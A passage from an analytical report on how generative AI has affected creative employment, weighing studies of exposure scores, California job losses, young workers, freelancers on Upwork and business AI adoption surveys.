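| Writing informational material | 55 | 35 | 94 |
| Designing print layouts | 62 | 24 | 89 |
| Composing or arranging music | 31 | 25 | 75 |
| Reviewing art or designs | 37 | 12 | 39 |
| Gathering information for news stories | 74 | 63 | 26 |

Composing ranks low for exposure here, although composers are near the top of Makridis's list. People use Claude for composing far more than its exposure would suggest, and they use it for news gathering less than its exposure would suggest. Vu and Laghaei think the seriousness of mistakes explains much of this. A business may accept a "good enough" layout from AI even when a designer would do it better, but an error in a news story can be serious. The usage figures include everyone who uses Claude, from professional designers to an office manager making a flyer.

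The Eloundou scores are also old by AI standards. Researchers generally use ratings from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and these measure exposure to language models more than to video generators. Actors score low because little of their work involves producing text, and the score barely accounts for software that can generate a convincing performer.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares exposure scores from nine raters and finds that, for every rater, workers in jobs with higher scores were more likely to report using AI. But it also cites Lambert and Schindler, who argue that exposure scores partly reflect remote work and the use of other software. If an exposed occupation shrinks, one of those could be the reason.

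### Are creative workers more exposed than others?

Vu and Laghaei put about 61% of Canada's creative workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, only slightly more than the 56% for all Canadian workers. They then divide jobs by "complementarity", which is high if AI would mostly assist the worker and low if it would more likely take over parts of the job.

| | Creative sector | All workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
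| High exposure, high complementarity | 25% | 27% |
| High exposure, low complementarity | 36% | 29% |
| Low exposure, high complementarity | 17% | 14% |
| Low exposure, low complementarity | 22% | 29% |

Vu and Laghaei's figures give little support to their conclusion that creative occupations have relatively high complementarity. About 42% of creative workers have high-complementarity jobs, compared with 41% of all workers. Among highly exposed workers, 41% of those in the creative sector have jobs that AI would mostly assist, compared with 48% overall.

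The sector average probably understates the exposure of writers and designers because it covers every occupation in the creative industries, which are defined to include amusement parks, golf courses and gyms. The job counts come from Canada's 2021 census, which predates ChatGPT, so they show who held at-risk jobs then but not whether those jobs have since disappeared.

### California's exposed occupations

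In Otis College's study of California, Patrick Adler and Taner Osman found that the state's creative economy shrank from 848,000 jobs in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025, a loss of 114,000, or 13%. Film, TV and sound lost 29.6% of their jobs and traditional media lost 33.8%.

These totals cover much more than Politano's. Otis College includes architecture, advertising, fashion, fine arts, and the manufacture of creative goods. It also includes "new media", its label for the technology side of the creative economy, which employs a quarter of the state's creative workers.

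To test whether AI was the main cause, Adler and Osman used three indices, including the Eloundou scores, to identify the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to it. By all three measures, those occupations grew faster than the rest of the economy. Writers, artists and software developers gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them. Otis College concludes that AI "is not responsible" for California's recent losses.

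The finding is evidence against the idea that AI has already replaced creative workers on a large scale, but it is weaker than it looks, partly because it is unclear which workers it covers. Otis College presents the chart as showing creative jobs in California, but states in its description of methods that the occupational figures come from national data. National figures can't show what happened to California's writers, who could have lost jobs while writers elsewhere gained them. If the figures are Californian, they depend on the few thousand households in the state that take part in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey, very few of which will include an animator or a composer.

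The household survey includes the self-employed, so a staff writer who loses their job and starts freelancing still counts as a writer, even if they have half as much work.

Software developers are a large occupation and work mainly in technology, so their growth could also lift the average for the whole exposed group. Otis College reports that writers and artists gained jobs too, so developers can't be the entire explanation, but it gives no separate totals for each occupation. The chart would be a much better test of Politano's argument without developers, because his argument is about media and the arts.

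Otis College adds that employers have posted two to three times as many advertisements for highly exposed occupations as for the least exposed ones since 2019, and that the gap hasn't narrowed. This is weak evidence about whether demand has fallen, because the ratio would be the same if employers had cut advertisements for both groups by a third.

Growth alone doesn't show that AI had no effect, either. Exposed occupations might have grown faster without it.

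### How much of the loss was specific to California?

Otis College also used shift-share analysis to separate California's problems from national ones. The method splits the change in a region's jobs into three parts. For each industry, the calculation is:

national part = starting jobs × growth of all US jobs

industry part = starting jobs × (US growth of the industry − growth of all US jobs)

regional part = starting jobs × (regional growth of the industry − US growth of the industry)

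Suppose California starts with 1,000 film jobs. Over the next few years, total US employment grows by 3%, film employment falls by 20% nationally, and film employment in California falls by 28%. The three parts are then:

national: 1,000 × 3% = +30

industry: 1,000 × (−20% − 3%) = −230

regional: 1,000 × (−28% + 20%) = −80

The parts add up to the 280 jobs California lost. Only the 80 in the regional part reflect the industry doing worse in California than elsewhere.

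Otis College applied this to the whole creative economy and found that California lost 57,000 more jobs after late 2022 than it would have if it had followed national trends. The state had previously gained 18,000 creative jobs between 2017 and 2019 and another 68,000 between 2020 and late 2022, mostly because of national growth.

The national and industry parts together account for the other 57,000 lost jobs. Total US employment was growing, so the national part should be positive, which means the industry part must be a loss of more than 57,000. If US employment grew by 3%, for example, the national part would be about +25,000 and the industry part about −82,000.

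If AI affected creative businesses equally across the country, its effect would fall entirely within this industry part. In the film example, AI could have caused the whole 20% national decline without adding to the regional loss. So attributing half of California's losses to California doesn't show what caused the other half. Otis College blames restructuring, such as the end of the streaming boom and the move of advertising to digital formats. That fits much of the evidence on film, but shift-share analysis can't distinguish the effects of restructuring from those of AI.

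Adler and Osman tested whether AI explained the regional part. California is an expensive place to do business, so its companies might have adopted AI sooner than others to save money. In that case, the state should have fallen furthest behind in the most exposed sectors. They found that it had instead fallen furthest behind in the least exposed sectors.

This test can only detect AI's effect if companies in California used AI more than companies elsewhere. By Otis College's own figures, about 21% of businesses in California used AI in late 2025, compared with 20% nationally. The test would therefore probably have found nothing even if AI had destroyed a great many creative jobs across the country.

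The sector figures behind the test are also doubtful. Otis College lists the four largest regional losses as 4,500 jobs in creative goods, 4,500 among independent artists and managers, 4,100 in fashion and 4,000 in new media. If none of the other five sectors lost more than 4,000, the most that all nine could have lost is:

17,100 + 5 × 4,000 = 37,100

That is about 20,000 short of the 57,000 total. Film alone should have been at the top of the list. California lost roughly 12,000 film and sound recording jobs between 2022 and 2025, a 28% drop compared with about 21% nationally. The breakdown by sector must be wrong, though the total may still be right.

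In its recommendations, Otis College says more modestly that the downturn is "not primarily" the result of AI. The evidence supports this claim much better than it supports the statement that AI is not responsible.

### How can an industry shrink while its exposed occupations grow?

Film and traditional media lost about a third of their jobs in California, while writers and artists gained some. There are several ways to reconcile these trends.

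One possibility is that most of the losses fall on other occupations. For example, a studio with 1,000 employees, including 200 writers, editors and animators whose jobs are exposed to AI, might cancel several series and lay off 250 carpenters, drivers and office staff. It would lose a quarter of its jobs, but none in the exposed occupations. Something similar may have happened in Hollywood, where work that requires crews on location shrank more than the rest of the business.

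Exposed workers can also move to other industries. In this hypothetical example, a third of the designers in media lose their jobs and companies elsewhere hire the same number:

| | Media | Other industries | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designers before | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Designers after | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Change | −33% | +14% | 0% |

A count by industry, like Politano's, would show a steep decline. A count by occupation would show no change.

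None of this rules out AI as a cause. In the example with the designers, media companies might have cut 100 jobs because they started using an image generator, or because they lost readers. Comparing exposed and unexposed workers at the same companies would help distinguish these causes, because replacement by AI should affect designers more than accountants, while a loss of readers would affect both. Zhao and Berman made this kind of comparison at large news sites and found evidence against replacement.

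### Artists' earnings, employment and hours

The *Journal of Cultural Economics* study avoids some of the problems with the California data by comparing artists only with other artists. An earlier version, Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), uses national data from 2017 to 2024 and gives a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each year.

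The data came mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of wages by occupation, which covers payroll jobs, and the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which also includes self-employed artists. The table compares how the more exposed and less exposed occupations did.

| Outcome | Source | More exposed compared with less exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings | Payroll jobs | Slightly higher, but not distinguishable from zero |
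| Earnings | All artists | Modestly higher in 2023, less so in 2024 |
| Employment | Payroll jobs | Weaker growth in 2023 in some estimates |
| Hours worked | All artists | Higher from 2022 to 2024 |

The study shows no sign of a collapse in artists' pay. However, Makridis told the W. P. Carey School of Business, for *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), that the standard errors were high, so the estimates are imprecise. For instance, an estimate of zero with a standard error of 4 percentage points would be compatible with anything from a loss of about 8% to a gain of the same size. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against a collapse than against a moderate loss.

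The employment result matters most for Politano's question. Some versions of the calculation show weaker employment growth in 2023 and others don't, and Makridis describes the differences as modest. Two summaries of the paper are too definite. The W. P. Carey School, where Makridis works, reports that AI has not significantly affected artists' employment, while Palmedo and colleagues cite the paper as having found lower employment among the most exposed artists.

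The strikes make 2023 especially hard to interpret. Actors have a low exposure score, and many lost months of work for reasons that had little to do with their own use of AI. Their lost work would make the more exposed occupations look better by comparison, unless the striking screenwriters, who have high scores, offset the effect.

The rise in hours is the clearest result, but AI probably didn't start it, because hours in the exposed occupations were already higher in 2022. The boom in film and TV production, which kept animators, producers and directors busy, may better explain the 2022 increase. AI could have contributed later, since people sometimes work more when a new tool lets them try more ideas.

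Makridis also analysed a Gallup panel in which about a quarter of artists said they used AI frequently, compared with about a fifth of all workers. On average, adopting AI had little effect on artists' job satisfaction or burnout.

### The gap among young workers

The most striking job losses in this research are among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They ranked occupations by their Eloundou scores and divided them into five groups.

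Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's main figure compares the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed work, so it does not mean that 19% of young people in exposed occupations lost their jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) is a separate study based on the government's household survey. Part of its estimated effect also comes from young people's jobs in healthcare and other in-person services holding up well.

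Older workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The gap among young workers arose because companies hired fewer of them into exposed occupations, while existing young workers did not leave any faster. Reduced hiring produces no layoff announcements, so it is easy to miss.

An occupation's total employment can also hide a loss of jobs among young workers. The household-survey study estimates that overall employment in exposed occupations fell by about 1.9%, with a standard error of 1.45 points, so the true change could be zero. But workers under 30 hold only about a quarter of these jobs, so if the whole decline fell on them, their employment would be down by 7% or 8%. The growth that Otis College found in exposed occupations could also hide a loss of entry-level jobs.

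### Is AI the cause of the gap?

Some of the evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that AI caused the gap, though they do not claim to have shown this. The gap was 15% when they first measured it, with data to July 2025, and it has grown since, as AI has improved. The losses are also largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

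However, the gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for education. The table shows the change in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Relative change | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
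| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education roughly halves the estimate. This could mean something else was hurting young graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their studies. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are especially good at knowledge that people learn from textbooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a plausible range.

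The trend before ChatGPT is another complication. Young people's jobs in the most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on jobs in the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss, complete by late 2022, only reversed the earlier gain. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

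The gap also looks much smaller in the national American Community Survey, where it was about 2 points by 2024 and the margin of error included zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% may not apply to the whole country.

### Does it apply to creative jobs?

Most of the ADP study's estimates cover more than 600 occupations, so they very likely include designers, editors and copywriters with full-time jobs, even those at banks and manufacturers, whom Politano's count leaves out. But the study's main results don't separate creative occupations from the rest. Its highlighted examples are software development and customer service.

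The sample leaves out much of the creative workforce. It doesn't include freelancers, and because the main sample covers only firms with records for the full five and a half years, it also excludes film's short-lived, single-project companies. Few of its firms have fewer than ten employees, so it misses many small design studios and local publishers.

The gap among young workers stayed much the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed every firm in the information sector, which includes media companies. This strengthens the evidence for a gap in the wider economy, but it also means the gap is weak evidence about Hollywood or newspapers.

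Young people's employment also fell in the fifth of occupations most exposed to image generators, a more relevant measure for visual artists. The decline was between 10% and 13% on this and four other alternative exposure scores. The occupations most exposed to image generators probably include many technical jobs that involve drawings or diagrams, so their decline isn't a direct measure of what happened to illustrators.

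Palmedo and colleagues come closest to studying young media workers. They found that film, publishing and broadcasting businesses employed fewer people aged 22 to 24 in cities and periods with more job advertisements for AI skills. The link became stronger after late 2022, as one would expect if companies were using AI to do junior employees' work, but a weaker link existed before ChatGPT. The advertisements also came from the whole information sector, including software companies, so in some cities the pattern could reflect young people leaving media for better-paid jobs in technology.

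## What has happened to freelancers?

Freelance writers have lost work on online job platforms since ChatGPT came out, and comparisons with work less exposed to AI suggest that AI caused much of the loss. The evidence for designers is weaker. The United States still seems to have at least as many self-employed writers as before ChatGPT. Both can be true because the official counts cover how many people are self-employed, not how much they earn.

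### How many creative workers are self-employed?

Payroll figures miss a freelance illustrator who loses every client. They also count a laid-off editor only as a lost job, even if the editor goes on to earn a good living on YouTube. The table gives a rough idea of how many people payroll figures leave out.

| Occupation | All jobs | Self-employed share | Self-employed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
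| Writers and authors | 140,300 | 65% | about 91,000 |
| Craft and fine artists | 53,400 | 58% | about 31,000 |
| Graphic designers | 267,200 | 18% | about 48,000 |
| Photographers | 145,000 | 81% (forecast) | about 117,000 |

The totals for writers, artists and photographers are for 2025 and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, *Craft and Fine Artists* and *Photographers*. The row for designers comes from Firsthand's *Digital Designers*, a careers page that may describe an earlier year. The share for photographers is a forecast for 2026 that the Bureau published in 2018 in *Small-business options*, so the last row is the least certain.

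Together, these occupations have about 287,000 self-employed jobs, roughly a third of the number of payroll jobs left in film, broadcasting and publishing. Video makers are missing from the table because these data have no separate occupation for them. The Bureau counts bloggers as writers.

For writers, it is possible to compare 2025 with the year before ChatGPT's release, using the 2021 figures in Truity's *Writer or Author*.

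| Writers and authors | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | about 54,300 | about 49,100 |
| Self-employed | about 88,500 | about 91,200 |
| Total | 142,800 | 140,300 |

The number of staff writers fell by about 10%, while the number of self-employed writers rose by about 3%. Both changes would follow if some staff writers lost their jobs and went freelance. Rounding in the published shares could account for half of the rise.

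The Bureau's 2018 forecast is a useful comparison because it predates generative AI. The Bureau expected 89,200 self-employed writers in 2026, slightly fewer than there actually were in 2025. It also expected 50,900 self-employed graphic designers, slightly more than the 48,000 in the table. Forecasts that far ahead are often wrong by more than this, and there is no sign of a collapse in either occupation.

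Survey estimates for 2024 also look stable. Data USA's *Writers & authors* shows 183,000 writers, 3% more than a year earlier, and Data USA's *Graphic designers* shows 278,000 designers, almost the same as a year earlier. These totals include employees as well as freelancers. The margins of error on the annual changes are about 8 percentage points for writers and 7 for designers, so either occupation could have shrunk by several per cent.

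### What do the self-employed earn?

The Bureau's median pay for writers, $76,910 a year, covers only employees, who are about a third of the total.

Tax records give some idea of what the others take in. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Businesses are Key Contributors to Gig Activities and Economic Growth Nationally* (2025) covers people who run a business without employees. The table shows its figures for independent artists, writers and performers.

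| | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sole proprietors | 907,569 | 1,043,306 | +15% |
| Total receipts | $18.9 billion | $25.4 billion | +34% |
| Average receipts | about $20,800 | about $24,300 | +17% |

Consumer prices rose by about 21% over the same five years, so average receipts fell by about 4% after inflation. Receipts are what customers paid, before subtracting the artist's expenses.

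The average is a poor guide to how people who live from their art are doing. The count includes anyone with receipts of $1,000 or more, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2022 Nonemployer Statistics* (2024), and for many of them this is a second income. The low threshold also hides losses, since a novelist whose receipts fell from $40,000 to $2,000 would still count as one business.

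These figures can't show much about AI, because they cover the pandemic and only one full year after ChatGPT's release. According to more recent FRED data, people in the same industry, including employees, worked 599 million hours in 2025, the most since the series began in 1987. Independent artists as a group have not stopped working, though they may be working longer for the same money.

### Writers and designers on Upwork

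Online job platforms offer better evidence about AI, because researchers can compare when work disappeared with when a new tool came out. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest of these platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared people who offered writing, editing and proofreading with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less.

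After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% relative to the comparison group, and their earnings fell by 5.2%. After OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, jobs for designers, image editors and artists fell by 2.1%, and their earnings fell by 5.2%.

The affected and unaffected groups had followed similar trends before the tools came out. The same pattern also appeared among different workers at different times, which a single shock to the economy would not easily produce.

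The 2% figure probably understates the loss. Freelancers on Upwork start a job only once every two or three months on average, so in most months they start none. To include those months, the calculation converts job counts to a scale that is like a logarithm but can handle zero. With so many zeros, a drop of 0.02 on that scale can mean jobs fell by much more than 2%.

Two of the paper's other estimates give a better idea of the size. A writer's chance of getting any new job in a given month fell by about 10%, and writers who did get work got about 4.7% fewer jobs. Together:

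0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86

That is a loss of about 14%, assuming the writers who got no jobs would otherwise have had as many as the rest. Freelancers in the data earned an average of about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 14% loss of earnings would be only about $28 a month.

The data also leave out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, so they would miss some of the worst losses. But some clients may have moved their freelancers off the platform, which would make losses look larger than they were, although Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that online and offline hiring don't substitute for each other much.

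### What happened to job postings?

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured demand more directly by counting the jobs that clients advertised. They used almost 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. Their comparison group was data entry, audio services and video services, which they considered harder to automate.

In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, freelance job posts for writing, software and engineering fell by 21% relative to a comparison group. Posts for writing alone fell by 30%. After image generators came out, posts for graphic design fell by 18% and those for 3D modelling by 16%. The drop was larger for work that people often searched for together with "ChatGPT", which supports the view that AI was the cause.

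The paper's summary statistics support the result for writing much better than the results for design. The table shows what share of all posts each type of work made up before and after the relevant AI tools came out. The next column adjusts for the comparison group, whose share also grew.

| Type of work | Share before | Share after | Change relative to comparison group | Paper's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
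| Writing | 10.0% | 7.9% | −29% | −30% |
| Graphic design | 22.2% | 24.3% | −1% | −18% |
| 3D modelling | 5.5% | 6.0% | −2% | −16% |

For graphic design, the comparison group's share rose from 12.2% to 13.5%, so the calculation is:

(24.3 ÷ 22.2) ÷ (13.5 ÷ 12.2) ≈ 0.99

By this measure, demand for designers barely changed relative to the comparison group. The paper's estimate most likely differs because it gives small and large countries equal weight, while the shares count every post equally. Demand may have fallen in many small countries and held up in the biggest ones.

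The estimate also uses logarithms of weekly counts, which can hide a decline in categories with very few posts. Audio work had only about one post per country per week. If every kind of work on the platform had shrunk by the same percentage, graphic design could still seem to have shrunk more than audio. Demirci and colleagues got similar results from several statistical methods, but those methods may share this weakness.

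The downturn in technology companies, which began at about the same time, may also have contributed to the decline in writing. A struggling start-up might cancel its blog posts before its data entry. That could explain part of the 30%, but probably not all of it, given the pattern in searches and the similar result on Upwork. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) also found that demand fell substantially in the parts of an online labour market that ChatGPT affected.

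### Have the effects grown since 2023?

Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a later article by the same researchers, reports that the losses on Upwork were still growing six to eight months after each tool came out. Newer evidence suggests that the losses didn't fade, though it identifies the cause less precisely.

The most recent figures come from Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, a study of business spending through Ramp, an expense-management company where Stevens works. beSpacific's *Payrolls to Prompts*, a summary of the study, reports how the spending changed:

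| Share of business spending | Late 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freelance platforms | 0.66% | 0.14% |
| AI model providers, such as OpenAI | 0 | 2.85% |

Freelance platforms lost nearly four-fifths of their share. Engineer's Codex reports that more than half of the businesses that used them in 2022 had stopped by 2025.

The timing of the fall in freelancers' share of company spending fits replacement by AI, but businesses often try a freelance platform and then stop using it, so the fall needs a comparison with the years before ChatGPT. Freelancers' share can also fall because a growing company spends more on everything else. AI's share rose more than five times as much as freelancers' share fell, so most of the AI spending must have been for purposes other than replacing freelancers. The figures also include programmers, who may account for much of the change.

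Other research shows which freelancers have suffered most. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues that found demand fell for writing and translation, especially for short jobs. In fields where AI mostly assists people, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for beginners. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds the same divide between language and technical work. If new work has replaced the old on these platforms, little of it seems to have gone to writers.

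Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, argues that freelancers with standardized skills are losing out, while those with complex expertise can adapt. This seems to conflict with the Upwork study, which found some evidence that AI hurt top freelancers most. But a high rating doesn't mean the work is complex. A copy editor with hundreds of perfect reviews may still do work that a client can easily give to ChatGPT.

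AI may also have changed the work that remains. A designer could earn less per project even without losing any clients. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who depend on AI risk losing their skills just as the market value of those skills falls. In Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*, designers said clients now expect some pitches within days instead of weeks.

Many of the people affected live outside the United States. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of these, 21 used AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, and 13 were in both groups. One designer said AI can make a logo in 15 minutes, a job that used to take three to five days. Thirty interviews can't show how much work has disappeared, but American figures would exclude these losses even if they covered every self-employed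 American.

### Translators, illustrators and voice actors

Translators were losing work to machines before ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues cite a study by Yilmaz and co-authors, which found that Google's machine translation reduced translators' employment by about 4.8% on average. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because such tools had already affected the field. The later drop that Teutloff and colleagues found may therefore partly continue an older trend, as the drop at newspapers does.

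Good figures for illustrators are hard to find because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them with painters and sculptors. That group had 28,900 jobs in 2025. The bureau expects competition from AI to reduce illustrators' employment, but it forecasts a loss of only 800 jobs in the whole group by 2035, since it also expects collectors and museums to keep buying art. This forecast isn't evidence that illustrators have already lost work.

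There is even less evidence about voice actors. The closest category in the platform studies is audio services, which Demirci and colleagues included in their comparison group. Its share of posts rose slightly after ChatGPT's release. But the category also covers audio production and sound design, and the data end in July 2023, before the much better synthetic voices now available.

### Do these results apply to salaried staff?

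Freelancers are much easier to replace than employees. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that a company can let a freelancer's contract expire without paying severance, and that clients usually hire freelancers for a single well-defined task, such as designing a logo. An employee does many tasks, including some that AI handles badly, such as dealing with a difficult client.

Suppose AI can do a fifth of a staff designer's work. A company with one designer has no whole job to cut, so it will probably give the designer other work. A company with ten designers could cut two. A company of any size that had been buying that fifth from freelancers could cancel the orders the same day. The platform estimates are therefore probably too high for salaried staff, at least in the short run. Hui and colleagues also warn against applying their numbers to traditional jobs.

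Freelancers' losses could be an early sign of what will happen to employees. If so, companies would probably reduce hiring first, since this is easier than laying people off. The drop in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fits that pattern, although most of the evidence for the drop comes from outside the creative industries.

But losses among freelancers can also protect employees. The magazine that stopped buying Bagwell's short stories said its in-house team would use AI tools instead. If other publishers do the same, freelance writers could lose a lot of work to AI while payroll employment stays level.

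### Have online creators made up for the lost jobs?

If social media creators are displacing traditional media, as Politano suggests, some of the lost work may have moved to people who make videos, podcasts or newsletters on their own. The official data don't count these creators separately, so it is hard to say how many there are or what they earn.

The tax records allow a rough test. Replacing the 189,000 payroll jobs lost in film, broadcasting and publishing at the median American wage of $50,980 would take:

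189,000 × $50,980 ≈ $9.6 billion a year

After inflation, the total receipts of independent artists, writers and performers grew by about $2.5 billion between 2018 and 2023. Even if online creators had earned all of that growth, it would equal only about a quarter of the lost pay, before subtracting their expenses. The average proprietor's receipts are $24,300, less than half the median wage.

This test could easily miss much of the creators' income. It stops in 2023, and some creators may appear in other industries, such as advertising or broadcasting. It also excludes successful creators who hire staff, because it counts only businesses without employees. The median wage may also be too high for film, where many jobs are part-time.

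Creators' earnings may have replaced more of the lost income than these figures suggest, but they did not necessarily go to the people who lost it. For example, a teenager's earnings from a gaming channel do little to help a camera operator in Los Angeles who has lost work.

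## How do creative firms use AI, and does it replace people?

About two in five American media companies use AI, according to official survey data, though often for office work or marketing. In post-production, AI can take over tasks with a clear right answer, such as erasing a stunt performer's wires from a shot, but correcting its mistakes can use up the time it saves. Few companies say AI has reduced their staff, but their answers probably miss some lost jobs, especially when a company doesn't hire an assistant it would once have hired.

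### How many creative firms use AI?

The best figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Otis College gives these rates from it:

| Industry | Share of firms using AI |
| --- | --- |
| Publishing | 46% |
| Film and sound recording | 43% |
| Broadcasting | 41% |
| Performing arts, sports and related | 19% |
| All US firms | 20% |

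Otis College labels the table 2024, but that date can't be right. Its text gives the date as late 2025 and quotes a question that the Census Bureau first asked in November 2025. Only about 5% of firms used AI in the winter of 2023–24, according to *AI and Employment*, a blog post by the economist Tabarrok (2026).

Late 2025 is closer but doesn't quite fit either. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census series by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a national rate of 17% to 18% for that period. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. Otis College may have mistakenly used expected rates, or it may have used a survey from the following spring.

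Still, the general level looks right. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use across the whole information sector at 39.7% in early May 2026. The three media rates are all higher, as is the 60% for computing and web hosting that Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day*, quotes from Goldman Sachs. Telecoms would need a much lower rate to bring the average down to 39.7%. That is possible, but it is safer to read the media figures as "about 40%" than to use them to rank the three industries. The publishing figure also includes software publishers, so it is weak evidence about newspapers.

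AI use has grown since then. The national rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Willison also reports that, because of an executive order, the survey question now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with an explanation that this used to be called AI. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people.

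In March 2026, Goldman Sachs found that broadcasters expected the biggest increase in AI use over the next six months. Broadcasting's job losses sped up after June. The timing suggests AI may have contributed, but broadcasters may not have increased their use of AI as they expected, and those that did may have used it for something other than replacing staff.

### What does answering "yes" mean?

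The survey question is whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the past two weeks, so a film company that used a chatbot once to draft an invoice counts the same as an animation studio that uses AI on every shot.

Using AI for office work seems to be common. Several production studios told Otis College that they used AI mainly for email, billing and dealing with suppliers. Netflix told shareholders in early 2026 that its AI work focused on advertising and merchandising, not on making films and series.

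The same is true of businesses generally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to a longer set of AI questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Among firms using AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for IT. Production and distribution were among the least common uses.

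Before November 2025, the survey asked only about AI use in "producing goods or services", which is closer to this section's question. About 10% of firms said yes in late 2025, compared with about 17% for the broader question a few weeks later, so perhaps two-fifths of the firms that now say yes use AI only in supporting work. The change also makes comparisons with earlier years misleading. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported a rate of 13.8% for the information sector in autumn 2023, and some of the rise since then, to 39.7%, comes from the new wording.

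These rates are percentages of companies, not workers. Nationally, 18% of firms used AI during the longer survey, but those firms employed 32% of workers. So most film workers could work for a company that uses AI even if most film companies don't.

The sector figures also leave out any company that operates in more than one sector, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). They would omit a company with both film studios and theme parks, so they probably exclude some of Hollywood's largest employers.

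Only about 10% of businesses answered the longer survey, which is voluntary. The Bureau adjusts for differences in size, state and sector, but it can't fully correct for the possibility that companies interested in AI were more likely to reply.

Other surveys find very different rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

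### Do companies say AI has cut jobs?

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months.

| Survey period | Increased | Decreased | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

These percentages almost certainly cover only firms that use AI, because 5.4% reported an effect in the first survey, when a smaller share of all American firms used AI.

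The information sector was the only one where more than 8% of firms reported an effect, about twice the average or more. Tabarrok doesn't say how many of those firms grew and how many shrank, and the sector includes software companies.

Replacing tasks was more common than cutting jobs. About 10% of firms using AI said it performed a task that an employee used to do, and 7.1% of those said it had taken over a large number of tasks:

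0.10 × 0.071 ≈ 0.7% of firms using AI

This is good evidence that AI had not caused large job losses across the economy by early 2026. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that companies using AI in more parts of the business, or investing more in changing how they operate, were more likely to report falling employment. AI may have allowed these companies to cut staff, or companies already planning cuts may have invested more in AI.

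The six-month window might miss slower changes, but results over a longer period are similar. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

Neither survey is a good test of audience loss, because managers whose newspaper has lost readers to AI search summaries could reasonably say that their own use of AI had no effect on employment.

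### Post-production, task by task

Averages for all businesses show little about how AI changes creative work. Otis College interviewed more than 20 people in California who worked in post-production, visual effects, animation, motion graphics and software. They said AI is reliable for tasks where anyone can check whether the result is right.

| Task | What it involves | AI's performance |
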